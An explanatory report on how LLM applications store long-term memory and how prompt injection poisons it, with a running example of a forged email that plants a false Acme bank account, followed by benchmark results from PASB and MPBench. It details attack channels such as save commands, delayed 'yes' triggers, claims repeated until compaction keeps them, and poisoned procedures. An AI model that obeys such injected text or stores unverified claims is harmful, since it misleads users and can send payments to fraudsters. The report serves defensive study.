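# Stored Memory in Language Model Applications and How Manipulated Output Can Corrupt It

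## What language model applications remember, and what prompt injection is

Language models are programs that produce text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Chat assistants, coding tools and customer service systems run on them, and many of these applications now keep notes. For example, a purchasing assistant may save a line about a supplier after one conversation and retrieve it weeks later, so that nobody has to explain the supplier again. The model itself often writes these notes in ordinary sentences, and the application later gives them back to the model as text.

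Someone who can influence what the model writes may therefore be able to plant a false note that can keep shaping replies long after the conversation that produced it. Security researchers call this memory poisoning. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* that an ordinary manipulation must be in the model's input each time it works, while a poisoned memory needs only one successful write. The model's own uncorrected mistakes corrupt saved notes just as much as attacks do.

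In a hypothetical example, an AI assistant at a small company reads the company's email, answers questions from staff and keeps notes about suppliers, including a firm named Acme. A forged email leads the assistant to save the wrong bank account number for Acme, and the person who pays the next invoice may never see that email.

### Weights, context window and long-term memory

An ordinary conversation doesn't change a language model, though after an hour with a chatbot it is easy to assume that the model has learned something about its user. The information it learned in training is stored in its weights, a very large set of numbers that everyday use doesn't change. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023) uses the usual term, "stateless", to mean that a language model carries no information from one call to the next.

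The application makes a conversation appear continuous. According to Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API*, developers who build on its Claude models by default send the full conversation history with every request. They can also write Claude's earlier replies in that history themselves. So the model has no copy of its own to check the history against. Anthropic is also testing an option to keep conversations on its own servers, but a stored conversation expires five minutes after the last request, and Anthropic deletes it within an hour of its last use.

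A model's context window is everything it can read at one time: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results the application has added. A session is one conversation or task, and when it ends the application discards this text. Context windows have grown a great deal, but Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* that even a large one does not make saved notes unnecessary. Although a larger window improves recall within a session, nothing in it passes automatically to the next one.

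Long-term memory is text that an application saves outside the model and can show it in later sessions. Each saved item is called a record. Dash and colleagues describe long-term memory as having three parts: a store S, a write function W that turns the contents of the context window into an update to the store, and a retrieval function R that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. Information from past sessions reaches the model only through R, whose output is added to the context window as text alongside the user's question and everything else.

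In *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) distinguish between memory stored as discrete readable units, in a model's weights, and in its internal states. Readable units are the most common form, and a person can open, edit or delete one. The other forms are harder to repair. For example, Lin and colleagues describe a system that merges each update into a matrix of numbers, so correcting one fact requires evidence about which updates produced it.

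Lin and colleagues also explain why long-term memory has become a separate security subject. Earlier security work on these systems centred on knowledge in the model's weights and on manipulation within a conversation. A store that the application writes to during normal use is separate from both the weights and the conversation, so neither retraining the model nor closing the chat cleans it.

### Embeddings and vector databases

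After a year, the office assistant may hold thousands of records, far more than is practical to include in every request. The application has to select the few that are relevant to the question. Matching words is a poor way to do this. For example, the question "When will our paper get here?" shares no words with the record that answers it, "Acme delivers stationery on Thursdays".

Embeddings avoid this problem. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. A separate model computes it so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. According to OpenAI's developer guide, *Vector embeddings*, a small distance between two lists suggests that the texts are closely related, and a large distance suggests that they are not. By default, the lists contain 1,536 numbers for the smaller of OpenAI's two current models and 3,072 for the larger.

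If an embedding had only two numbers, the employee's question might be (0.8, 0.3), the Acme record (0.9, 0.2), and a record about replacing the office kettle (0.1, 0.9). On a graph, the question would be close to the Acme record and far from the kettle record. Real embeddings work the same way with many more dimensions, none of which needs to have a meaning a person could name.

A vector database stores these lists, usually with the text of each record and labels such as a date or a user's name. To search it, the application computes the embedding of the query and requests the records whose embeddings are closest, usually measured by cosine similarity. The developer sets the number of records returned, called k. Unlike an ordinary database, which looks mainly for exact matches, a vector database returns near ones, and most products give slightly approximate results to make searches faster.

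Closeness measures what a text is about, not whether it is true or who wrote it. The correct record of Acme's bank account and a forged one will both lie close to the question "Where do we send Acme's payment?", and nothing in their lists of numbers identifies the forgery. Srivastava and He (2025) argue in *MemoryGraft* that similarity becomes a stand-in for reliability in this way. The memory systems they reviewed treat stored experience as trustworthy and rarely keep provenance, meaning information about where a record came from.

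### Document search and application memory

Engineers used this machinery to search documents before they used it for notes. In retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, a developer loads a collection such as product manuals or contracts, the application finds the passages closest to a question, and the model answers with those passages in its context window. Hu and colleagues say the aim is to base answers on current facts and reduce fabrication. In classical RAG, the collection comes from outside the application and changes only when somebody updates it.

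Application memory runs the same search on records that the application wrote itself. *Grounding Agent Memory* (2026) describes it as extending RAG from outside collections to the accumulated experience of an agent, a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as web search or email. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* contrasts a fixed, read-only memory with one that an agent can also write to.

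RAG and agent memory overlap. Both use vector indexes and search by meaning, and some document-search systems now update their stores as they work. Hu and colleagues note that researchers in both fields have claimed HippoRAG as their own. They instead distinguish the two by task. RAG mostly serves single questions over a large body of outside text, while agent memory serves long interactions in which earlier events matter later. They concede that this distinction still leaves many cases unclear.

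How text enters a store determines how an attacker can corrupt it. To corrupt the office's contract folder, an attacker has to get a document into it. That isn't necessary with the assistant's notes, because the model writes them as it works, and anything that influences what it writes may end up in the store. An assistant that files whole web pages among its notes falls between these two cases, but it shares the notes' weakness because the model still decides what to file.

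Three systems from 2023 set much of the pattern for stored memory. Generative Agents, a simulation whose characters could plan events such as a party, kept a stream of observations and chose among them by recency, importance and relevance. MemoryBank stored past events as embeddings and modelled forgetting on a curve from human psychology. MemGPT treated the context window like a computer's working memory, moving information in and out of a larger store. Hu and colleagues note that MemoryBank and MemGPT were presented as memory for language models because nobody had yet settled what an "agent" was. Srivastava and He criticize both systems, and the later designs they survey, for not considering what happens when an adversary contributes some of the content.

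### Facts, experiences and procedures

Dash and colleagues sort long-term memory into three types. Factual memory holds statements about the user or the world, such as "Acme delivers on Thursdays and expects payment within thirty days." Experience memory holds past actions and their results. For example, in March the assistant wrote to the accounts contact about a duplicate Acme invoice, and Acme cancelled it. Procedural memory holds reusable instructions, such as the steps for paying Acme: match the invoice to an order, ask a manager if the sum is large, then schedule the transfer.

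Names for the types of memory vary. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* borrows "semantic" and "episodic" from psychology for facts and experiences, and its "procedural" memory includes the model's weights and the program code around it. Hu and colleagues have no separate class for procedures in their main division. The types can also overlap. Reflexion, an early agent, reviewed its failed attempts at a task and saved conclusions such as the absence of a dishwasher in the kitchen, a fact drawn from experience.

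The type of memory matters because a corrupted record affects the agent differently in each. A false fact misinforms it, while a false experience becomes an example to copy, since many agents retrieve past cases to guide how they handle new ones. A false procedure has a more direct effect because the agent may simply carry it out. Dash and colleagues rate procedural memory the higher-impact target for this reason. In 2023, *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* warned that letting agents write new procedures was "significantly riskier" than letting them write facts or experiences, though its concern was bugs and agents subverting their designers' intentions, not outside attackers. Procedures may also be harder to audit. Lin and colleagues observe that a system may compile one skill from the traces of several earlier tasks, and that skill would then have several origins to check.

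### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that a model follows as an instruction although it came from someone with no authority to give one. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, technical director David C attributes the problem to how developers build applications. They join their own instructions and untrusted content into a single prompt, then treat the model's response as though a firm boundary had separated the two.

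In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions into the application. Early demonstrations got models to abandon the task a developer had set or to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in text, such as a document, that the application later reads on another person's behalf, so he never has to use the application himself. David C gives the example of recruitment software that scores CVs. A candidate hides a sentence in the CV telling the software to approve him, and the model follows it.

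Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They demonstrated it against code-completion tools, test applications of their own, and Bing's chat service, which ran on GPT-4. The demonstrations showed that the attack was feasible but did not measure how often it succeeds. The paper also lists possible consequences, including an injection that copies itself into an application's memory and so survives into later sessions, and one that writes itself into a memory shared with other applications.

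David C explains why a model can't just ignore instructions that turn up in a document by contrasting prompt injection with an older problem, SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers largely solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's data to the database separately, so that the database can never run the data as a command. A language model has no such separation. It receives the system prompt, the user's question and the body of a stranger's email as one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words) and predicts the next token.

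Developers can make prompt injection less likely to succeed by training models to prioritize real instructions, marking untrusted passages, and running detectors over incoming text. David C supports these measures but regards them as imposing a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not make one. He argues from how current models work that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He advises treating the model as a confused deputy, a component that someone without its privileges can trick into acting, and limiting what it can do. Permission to write to long-term memory is one of those privileges.

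Dash and colleagues add that when text from several sources shares a context window, a model cannot reliably tell which source a statement came from. A forged email therefore does not need to contain a command. It can state that Acme has changed banks, and if the model does not keep track of the source, the claim may go into the notes as something the company knows. Strictly speaking, this is a planted falsehood rather than an injection, and a filter that looks for suspicious instructions would miss it.

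### Outsiders, fellow users and attackers with write access

The main threat to an application like the office assistant is an outsider who controls a web page, email or file that the assistant reads, but who has no direct access to the database. "Attacker", without further description, means this person. Dash and colleagues use a strict definition, in which the outsider cannot read or change the memory, alter the system prompt, pose as the user or watch the model's intermediate reasoning, and does not know which model is running. The outsider can only read public documentation and try to place text where the assistant will come across it.

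Srivastava and He study a similar attacker, who supplies documentation, such as the explanatory file that accompanies a software project, but cannot edit the store. They make one assumption in the attacker's favor, that the agent will run program code it finds inside such files. An assistant that only reads its documents is harder to attack than theirs.

An attacker who is an ordinary user of a shared system has an advantage, because he can talk to the assistant directly and see how it responds. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) study such an attacker, who sends normal queries, reads the answers, and tries to leave records that will mislead another user. In their medical example, a later request about one patient's prescription retrieves another patient's. The attacker cannot edit the store or alter the victim's question,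 but the attack requires all users to share one memory bank. Dong and colleagues say this design is common. They acknowledge that if each user had a separate store, the attacker would first need something like a hijacked account. Dash and colleagues exclude shared stores from their study, treating them as a stronger threat.

Other research assumes the attacker has write access, meaning they can add records directly to the store. AgentPoison, a 2024 attack cited by Dong and colleagues, inserts records that take effect when a particular trigger appears in the input. Few outsiders have this access. An attacker would need to be an insider, breach the database or control a source that fills the store. These experiments show how a bad record behaves once it is stored. However, their success rates leave out the step where an outsider is most likely to fail, which is getting the record into the store,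 so they don't measure the chance that a forged email about Acme will do the same harm.

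## How an application turns model output into stored records

Most records enter long-term memory during ordinary work, without any attack. Suppose an employee asks the office assistant when Acme's latest invoice is due. The assistant opens the invoice, dated 1 April, and replies that payment is due on 1 May because the company pays Acme on 30-day terms. Soon afterwards, the application stores a new record, "Acme is paid on 30-day terms".

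The memory writer is the component that decides what to save. It can be the same model that answered the question, using a tool to save a note, or a separate memory manager that reads the conversation afterwards. Mem0, a memory service that developers connect to their own applications, uses a separate manager and documents each step.

### From a conversation to a record

The application first passes the new messages to the memory writer. According to *Add Memories*, a page of Mem0's developer documentation, the service queues them and processes them in the background, so the employee can get an answer before the record exists. The writer also receives up to ten recent messages from the same session as context, according to Mem0's changelog, *SDK & Tools* (2026).

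Mem0's *Open Source*, a guide to the current version, describes the remaining steps. The service retrieves the ten stored records most closely related to the conversation and gives them to a language model along with the messages. In a single call, the model extracts every distinct new fact. From the Acme exchange, it might extract the payment terms and the due date of this invoice.

The service then computes an embedding for each extracted statement, along with a hash, a short code calculated from the exact text. If a record with the same hash already exists, the service drops the new one. This catches only word-for-word repeats. A reworded statement such as "Acme's payment terms are 30 days" has a different hash, so the service relies on the model to identify it as a duplicate using the ten related records. The service stores the remaining statements in the vector database, each with its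 text, embedding, identifier and labels. Finally, it picks out names such as "Acme" and links the records that share them, which raises their ranking in later searches.

The payment terms in this example came from the assistant's reply, and an older version of Mem0 might have skipped them for that reason. Mem0's *Introducing The Token-Efficient Memory Algorithm* (2026) explains that the company's earlier system often ignored what the assistant said and kept only what the user had stated. The current one stores both "with equal weight". On LongMemEval, a benchmark of recall over long conversations, Mem0 reports that its score on questions about the assistant's own statements rose from 46.4 to 98.2. The change helps users who expect the assistant to remember what it told them, but it also makes a mistake in a reply more likely to become a record.

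### Adding, merging and overwriting

Until April 2026, Mem0 also compared each new fact with its stored records. According to the company's own paper, *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025), the system retrieved the ten records most similar to the fact, and a model chose whether to add the fact, use it to extend an existing record, delete a record that the fact contradicted, or change nothing. The model made this choice without a fixed rule or separate classifier.

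If Acme later agreed to 60-day terms, the older system might have deleted the 30-day record. The current system keeps that record and adds the 60-day one. Mem0 made the change because overwriting sometimes erased important details and deletion sometimes removed facts that mattered later. In Mem0's example, a user moves from New York to San Francisco, and knowing about the move is more useful than knowing only the current city.

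The drawback is that the store now keeps contradictory records, and search has to rank the right one first. According to Mem0's guide, the most relevant and current record should rank highest. The company's own tests suggest this is hard. On BEAM, a benchmark with conversation histories of a million tokens or more, the new system scored 64.1 overall at the million-token size but 35.7 on resolving contradictions, its lowest result among ten categories. It did better, at 65.0, on questions about updated knowledge.

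Other recent designs still let a model change existing records, though some restrict these changes. *MemFactory* (2026), a framework for building and training memory systems, keeps the four choices of the older Mem0. The prompt in *Memory-R2* (2026) lets the model delete a record only if a new fact proves it false, not if the record is merely out of date. The prompt also includes a warning that similarity search may have returned records on unrelated subjects. *MemGuard* (2026) has no delete option at this step, and its prompt instructs the model to add a new record when in doubt, to avoid overwriting valid history.

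Overwriting can also hide a change. In *Uni-Mem* (2026), a separate memory manager uses search, create, update and delete tools. An update replaces a record's text and embedding but keeps its identifier. The Acme record could change from 30 days to 60, and any software that tracks it by identifier would still treat it as the same record.

### What the Acme record contains

The table shows the Acme record roughly as Mem0 would store it, followed by two items that would help someone check it later.

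| Field | Content | Does it show who stated the fact? |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A unique code | No |
| Text | "Acme is paid on 30-day terms" | No |
| Embedding | A list of numbers | No |
| Hash | A code computed from the text | No |
| Creation time | When the service saved the record | No |
| User, agent and session labels | The employee, the office assistant, this conversation | Only who took part |
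| Attribution | The assistant | Yes, but not where the assistant got it |
| Source message | The reply that contained the fact | Yes, but default records have no exact link to it |
| Source document | The invoice the assistant read | Yes, but only if the developer adds it |

The user label determines whose memory a record belongs to, but it can be mistaken for the source of the information. The Acme record will carry the employee's label although the employee never mentioned payment terms. Mem0's attribution field is more useful for identifying the source. Mem0's search results have included the field since a release of 24 June 2026, and its documentation distinguishes "assistant-attributed" memories from the rest, which suggests that the field separates the assistant's statements from the user's. For the Acme record, the value "assistant" would be correct but incomplete, since the assistant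 was repeating an invoice.

An independent review of the company's code from May 2026, also titled *Mem0* (2026), found that a later reviewer could not tell from the default records which exact passage a memory came from, which version of the prompt extracted it, or whether a person had approved it. A developer can attach extra labels, such as the name of the invoice, but Mem0 applies a request's labels to every memory it extracts from that request. A fact that came from the employee would therefore also be labeled with the invoice's name.

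Other systems keep different amounts of this information. The example records in *Memory-R2* include the speaker's name. In *Mem-T* (2026), the tool that adds a record to the vector database accepts the text and three timestamps (when the conversation turn took place, and when the event began and ended). Only the text is required, and there is no field for a speaker or source. Dash and colleagues conclude that current agent systems have no robust way of tracking where stored entries came from. That may be slightly too harsh on systems that record the speaker, but a speaker's name would not identify the invoice as the source.

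### What systems save and who decides

Extracted facts are only one kind of stored memory. After the same Acme exchange, other designs would save something different.

| Design | What it might save | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Raw session notes | The question, the reply and perhaps the text of the invoice | The application, which saves everything |
| Extracted facts | "Acme is paid on 30-day terms" | A model following an extraction prompt |
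| The model's own tool call | A short note about Acme's terms | The user who asks for it, or the model under a standing instruction |
| Compaction summary | A paragraph about the whole session, which may or may not mention the terms | The application chooses the moment and a model chooses the content |
| Reusable procedure | Steps for working out when an invoice is due | The model, if it judges the task worth repeating |

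Raw notes preserve the most evidence. Mem0 has an option to store each message verbatim and skip the extraction step. A memory system's input can include much more than the conversation. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for poisoned memory, gives each memory system the user's request, the assistant's messages, its tool calls, the results of those calls and the final reply. In the Acme example, the full text of the invoice would go to the memory writer. The benchmark leaves out any memories the assistant retrieved during the session, because otherwise the system would copy old records into new ones.

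Dash and colleagues examine what prompts an agent to save something and whose judgment determines the content. If the employee says "remember that Acme gets 30 days", the agent stores that statement. More often, a standing instruction in the system prompt leaves the choice to the model. In OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, the instruction is essentially to save relevant or important information, and the model decides what qualifies.

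Compaction replaces a long history with a summary that the model writes. It usually happens when the context window is nearly full or the session is ending, whether or not the conversation contained anything worth keeping. If the application saves the summary, the payment terms survive only if the model included them.

An agent bases procedures on how a task went. Dash and colleagues list events that can lead it to write one, including a new workflow, recovery from an error, a correction by the user and a successful result. The agent may then turn its work on Acme's invoice into general instructions for handling invoices.

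### Five open-source memory systems

Yang and colleagues run their benchmark on five open-source systems, which cover most of the ways of organising a store. A later section compares how the five perform under attack.

Mem0 stores extracted facts as separate records in a vector database. Its automatic writes only add records, but a developer can update or delete them directly. Mem0 also used to offer an optional graph database, which the 2026 release replaced with links between records that mention the same name.

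A-MEM links its notes to one another and can rewrite older notes when new ones arrive. The Acme payment note might be linked to a note about the duplicate invoice in March. The wording of the Acme note may depend on things the assistant learned long after saving it.

Letta, which grew out of MemGPT, keeps some memory in the context window and the rest in a larger store outside it. For example, a company's current payment terms with Acme might be in the context window, while the invoice history stays in the store until the assistant needs it.

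Graphiti stores a graph of entities and the relationships between them. The company and Acme would each be a point in the graph, and the payment terms would belong to the connection between them. Zep, the company that develops Graphiti, describes its service in its *Mem0 Migration* guide as a graph for each user that combines chat messages with business data and tracks how facts change over time. A system like this can treat 30-day terms and 60-day terms as successive states of one relationship, whereas a plain vector database would store them as two similar sentences.

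Memora links semantic memory with episodic memory. The payment terms would be a fact, and the conversation about the April invoice would be an episode. A search that finds the fact could also return the linked episode, which might show where the fact came from.

### Memory without vector search

Some products with a memory don't use vector search. If an assistant has only a few dozen short notes about one user, the application can put all of them in the context window at the start of every session. The model then receives every note, whether or not it is relevant to the question.

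Other assistants store memory in text files, including two described in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). OpenClaw's built-in memory plugin writes plain-text Markdown files in the folder where the agent works. Hermes-Agent, another open-source personal assistant, keeps a profile of the user, a file of memories and a set of reusable skills, and a background process rewrites entries in the profile and the memory file.

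A person can open and correct these files without special software, but a line in a text file usually has even fewer labels than a database record. If the Acme payment terms were one line in such a file, nothing would show who had added it unless the line itself did.

### How saving changes a statement

Writing a memory involves rewording, and the new wording can be stronger than the original. Lin and colleagues point out that a summarizer acting entirely within its permissions can turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. If the employee had said "I think we pay Acme after 30 days", the record might still have read "Acme is paid on 30-day terms".

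Mao and colleagues built a benchmark, PASB, to measure this effect in Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw, running each with sixteen models. They took 100 claims and phrased each in four ways: as a personal opinion, as a note the user had written, as a fact about the situation and as a procedure for future tasks. They also spread each version over a conversation in four ways, which gives 1,600 tasks. Each task begins with a five-turn chat in which the user makes the claim. The researchers then wipe the conversation and ask three neutral questions in a new session, so the claim can carry over only through notes the agent chose to write.

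In one task, the user insisted that throwing belongings away is never the right way to deal with a cluttered room and described a keep-everything method called Sentimental Archiving. The agent wrote in its user profile that the user preferred this method. In the next session, the user asked for a decluttering guide for a client without mentioning the method, and the agent told the client to catalogue every item under Sentimental Archiving.

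Mao and colleagues report that the saved note gave the claim more authority than the user did in 38.8% of runs, by presenting it as a stable preference, a background fact or a reusable procedure. In 25.0% of runs the note no longer attributed the claim to anyone. It isn't entirely clear what total these percentages are based on. For one model, MiniMax-M3 running in Hermes-Agent, the paper gives a rate of 34.1% for overstated claims but only 22.8% for saving the claim at all. The overstated notes can't outnumber the saved ones, so the two rates must be calculated differently. The figures are good evidence that this rewording happens, but weaker evidence of how often.

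The phrasing of a claim strongly affected whether the agent saved it. Hermes-Agent saved claims phrased as a user's own note in 74% of runs and those phrased as personal opinions in 23%. OpenClaw saved claims phrased as procedures in 77% of runs and those phrased as opinions in 7%. The underlying claims were the same, so an agent is much more likely to save a user's guess if the user states it as a rule.

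Saved claims also influenced later answers. Another model, Kimi-K2.6, scored whether the answers in the second chat agreed with the claim, used it in their reasoning, treated it as fact or stretched it beyond its original scope. The average failure rate on these four measures was 68.1% when the agent had saved the claim and 35.6% when it had not. The gap appeared in all 32 combinations of model and assistant. The scoring is approximate. On a sample of 50 tasks, Kimi-K2.6's scores were within one point of a human's on a five-point scale for 88% of answers, and a one-point difference can change whether an answer counts as a failure.

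Part of the gap may arise because the agents choose what to save. An agent that finds a claim convincing is probably more likely both to save it and to repeat it when asked a related question, with or without a note. Comparing runs of the same task reduces this problem because the claim is the same in each, and the gap was still 28.4 points. But the agent may still have found the claim more convincing in some runs than in others.

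An experiment on MiniMax-M3 gives stronger evidence that saving the claim causes later failures. A strong instruction against saving the claim reduced the share of runs in which Hermes-Agent saved it from 22.8% to 14.2%. The later failure rate fell from 35.3% to 29.3%, which is about the rate in runs that had saved nothing. The results for OpenClaw were similar. Retracting the claim in conversation helped less than asking the agent to correct or delete the note, which suggests that much of the influence came from the note itself.

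Newer models were better at resisting doubtful claims. With Hermes-Agent, the failure rate fell from 70.8% for GPT-5.5 to 15.2% for its successor, GPT-6 Sol. Across the four model families with both a newer and an older generation, the newer models also saved claims less often. But when they did save a claim, they failed 2.4 times as often as when they did not (40.8% against 16.8%). For the older models, the ratio was 1.6.

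## How a manipulated response gets written into memory

In the PASB tests, the doubtful claim came from the user, who knew about it. The application saves an attacker's claim by the same steps, but the user may never learn that the record exists.

### An early demonstration

Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that a compromised model could write to its own memory and be compromised again when it read the memory back. They built a chat application on GPT-4 with several tools, one of which let the model save text under a name and retrieve it later. They started with a model already compromised by an injection. Following the injected instructions, it saved a note containing an instruction to talk like a pirate and an accurate description of the conversation's topic. The researchers then reset the assistant, which went back to normal. When the user asked it to read the last conversation from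 memory, it opened the note and started talking like a pirate again.

The pirate accent stood in for something harmful. The test supports only the claim that text an attacker has induced a model to save can take effect again in a session that contains no other trace of the attack. It does not show how easily an outsider could compromise the model in the first place, because the researchers assumed that step. The store was a plain list of names and texts, not a vector database, and the user asked for the note directly, so the test did not involve a similarity search.

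The application also returned the saved note to the model as a system message, where developers put their own instructions. A model is more likely to follow text there than in an ordinary document, so the result might have been weaker if the note had come back as plain data. Greshake and colleagues published a single run and left success rates to future work, because the outcome of a live conversation depends on what the user asks.

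### From a forged email to a saved record

A saved fact can do as much damage as an instruction like the pirate note, and it is harder to notice. Suppose an attacker emails the company in Acme's name and gives new bank details. An employee asks the office assistant whether anything has come in from Acme this week. The assistant opens the mailbox, and the text of the email enters the context window. It replies that Acme has sent its April invoice and that Acme's invoices are now paid to a new account. The memory writer reads the exchange and saves the record "Acme's invoices are now paid to a new account", followed by the account number.

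A manipulated response can be written into memory without any component malfunctioning. Yang and colleagues describe the general process as M<sub>t</sub> = U(M<sub>t−1</sub>, τ<sub>t</sub>), where M<sub>t</sub> is the state of the memory after session t, τ<sub>t</sub> is everything that happened in the session, and U is whatever extracting, linking or merging the memory system does. In their model, the attacker changes the result of a tool call, such as the text of an email, but not the user's request, the system prompt or the memory software. Since U works from the whole session, the altered result becomes part of the input for the next record, and later sessions retrieve from the updated memory.

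The claim loses its source on the way from the email to the memory record. The email had a sender's address and a date that somebody could check. The reply presented the claim as the assistant's own statement and changed it from something Acme had supposedly announced to something Acme now does. As with the payment terms, the record's labels show only who took part in the conversation, so nothing in it leads back to the forged email, which is probably still in the mailbox. An investigator who searched the store for the email's wording might also find nothing, because the memory writer often rewords its source, according to *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026).

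A more careful note would have been "An email dated 3 April gave new bank details for Acme; nobody has confirmed them." It is only slightly longer and gives the next reader a reason to phone Acme. "Acme says its account has changed" would be less helpful because it repeats the forger's claim to be Acme. Recording the address the email actually came from would be more useful.

Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026), in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, tested a very similar attack. In their main example, an attacker emails an office assistant that a colleague's address has changed, the assistant saves the new address, and a later message to the colleague goes to the attacker. They adapted five memory systems (A-MEM, Mem0, ExpeL, Letta and MemoryOS) to work as email and calendar assistants, and ran each with four models. Before each attack, the store held the records of a simulated five-day working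 week. Across 16 scenarios, each repeated five times, the false content reached the store in about 98% of attempts, and the agents acted on it at an average rate of about 60%.

The 98% figure is largely due to how these assistants save messages. Every incoming message went automatically to the function that creates memories, without a model first deciding whether to save it. Only Mem0 and ExpeL fell below 100%, because they transform the content before saving it and sometimes lost the attacker's part. The researchers also wrote the software that connected the five systems to email, so the figure applies to their adapted versions, not to Mem0 or Letta as a company might install them.

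### Four ways into the store

Other agents are more selective about what they write to memory. Dash and colleagues distinguish four channels through which an agent writes to long-term memory, according to what triggers the write and what determines the content. They call a write direct if an instruction dictates the content, and inferred if the model works out the content itself. They also list nine weaknesses that expose these channels to attack. Two are in the model, two in the wording of prompts and five in the design of the agent.

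| Channel | What triggers the write | What determines the content | Weaknesses that matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to save something | The request itself | The model can't separate instructions from data; nothing checks a write before storage; all sources share one context window |
| Standing save policy | Any content the agent meets while working | The model's judgment of what fits the policy | The model loses track of sources; the policy is vague; no check before storage; shared context window |
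| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The compaction prompt and the model's summary | The model loses track of sources; the prompt doesn't filter by source; outside text can bring compaction on; no check before storage; shared context window |
| Experience turned into procedure | A new workflow, a recovery from error, a correction or a success | The agent's judgment that the work is reusable | Nothing inspects a new procedure; later revisions reinforce what is already in it |

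The attacker's email could explicitly instruct the assistant to remember the new account. Only the employee is entitled to make such a request, but the model receives the employee's messages and the email as text in the same context window. In a variant, the request takes effect only if the user later gives an ordinary answer such as "yes". The assistant asks whether to go ahead, the employee agrees to what looks like a routine question, and the employee seems to have approved the write.

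Under a standing save policy, an assistant can save information without being asked. OpenClaw's policy requires only that the information be relevant or important, and a supplier's new bank details easily qualify, whether the email containing them is genuine or forged. Dash and colleagues point out that the attacker doesn't need to know how the policy is worded, only to write something that an assistant in that office would plausibly save. A tighter policy could help, such as one that never saves payment details from email, but someone has to think of each category to exclude in advance.

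Compaction gives the attacker less control over when memory is written but more over what it emphasizes. When the model shortens a long session, it treats everything in the window alike, including text from strangers. A claim that appears several times looks important and tends to stay in the summary. If the new account number appears in the email, an attached invoice and a follow-up message, the summary will probably mention it. A long outside document can also make compaction happen sooner by filling the window.

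Procedures are the most troubling case for a company that pays invoices. Suppose the assistant pays Acme's April invoice using the details in the forged email, then saves the task as a reusable procedure that includes the attacker's account. Next month it follows the procedure and pays the attacker again. Neither transfer produces an error. Dash and colleagues warn that an agent which revises its own procedures treats each step that ran without an error as confirmed and builds further steps around it. They found this weakness only in Hermes-Agent, the second of the two agents they tested, because OpenClaw does not turn its experience into procedures in this way.

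The channels overlap in practice. An assistant might save the account number under its standing policy and later include it in a compaction summary, leaving two records that seem to support each other. Dash and colleagues identified the nine weaknesses by studying how the agents are built. They didn't remove the weaknesses one at a time to see how much each contributes, so the table shows where a designer might look but gives little evidence about which repair would matter most.

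### MPBench

Dash and colleagues then built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure how often attacks through these channels succeed. Its 3,240 cases, which a language model wrote from templates, cover six kinds of attack and seven kinds of work, including email, calendars, web browsing and running code. Of these cases, 240 test the writing of procedures and apply only to Hermes-Agent. Dash and colleagues ran both agents on a single model, GPT-OSS-120B, with the default system prompts and memory settings.

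Each case has two stages. In the first, the user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent reads something containing the attacker's text while doing it. When the session ends, a separate model checks whether any stored record contains the instruction or claim the attacker wanted there, even if paraphrased. The attack success rate is the share of cases in which it finds one, which this report calls a write rate.

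In the second stage, the user starts a new session with a related question, and the judging model decides whether the agent's response reflects the planted record. Dash and colleagues use the term retrieval success rate for the share of successful writes that lead to such a response. The name is misleading because the rate measures changed behavior, so a record that the agent retrieved but ignored would count as a failure.

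| Attack | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later behavior changed, if saved | Hermes-Agent: saved | Hermes-Agent: later behavior changed, if saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to save something | 18.25% | 44.23% | 42.67% | 86.33% |
| Command that waits for the user's "yes" | 67.89% | 13.79% | 76.00% | 92.76% |
| Claim repeated until compaction keeps it | 45.10% | 11.31% | 85.17% | 69.86% |
| Plausible false fact | 8.33% | 5.93% | 64.50% | 42.12% |
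| False account of a past success | 31.67% | 11.72% | 73.33% | 35.45% |
| Bad step in a new procedure | Not applicable | Not applicable | 58.33% | 61.67% |
| Average | 34.25% | 17.40% | 66.67% | 64.70% |

The second rate covers only attempts that were saved to memory, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that were saved and later changed what the agent did. Averaged over the kinds of attack, this share is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes-Agent, a much wider gap than the one between their write rates. The extra procedure cases don't explain the gap, since Hermes-Agent saved the attacker's content in 68% of cases on the five kinds of attack that both agents faced.

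Both agents used the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues attribute Hermes-Agent's higher write rate to its more permissive save policy and its low compaction threshold of 2,200 characters, less than a page of text. The research on doubtful user claims offers some support, since Hermes-Agent also saved opinions more readily than OpenClaw in that work. In the second stage, Hermes-Agent loads a copy of its memory into the system prompt at the start of each session, so the model always sees a planted record. OpenClaw's model sees a record only if it decides to call a search tool and the search returns it. OpenClaw's lower figure therefore reflects both records the model never retrieved and records it read and disregarded, and the benchmark doesn't separate the two.

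Dash and colleagues conclude that attacks succeed more often when an agent writes and reads its memory more freely. That seems plausible, but their evidence is a comparison of two agents that differ in several ways. Varying the save policy within one agent would have been a better test.

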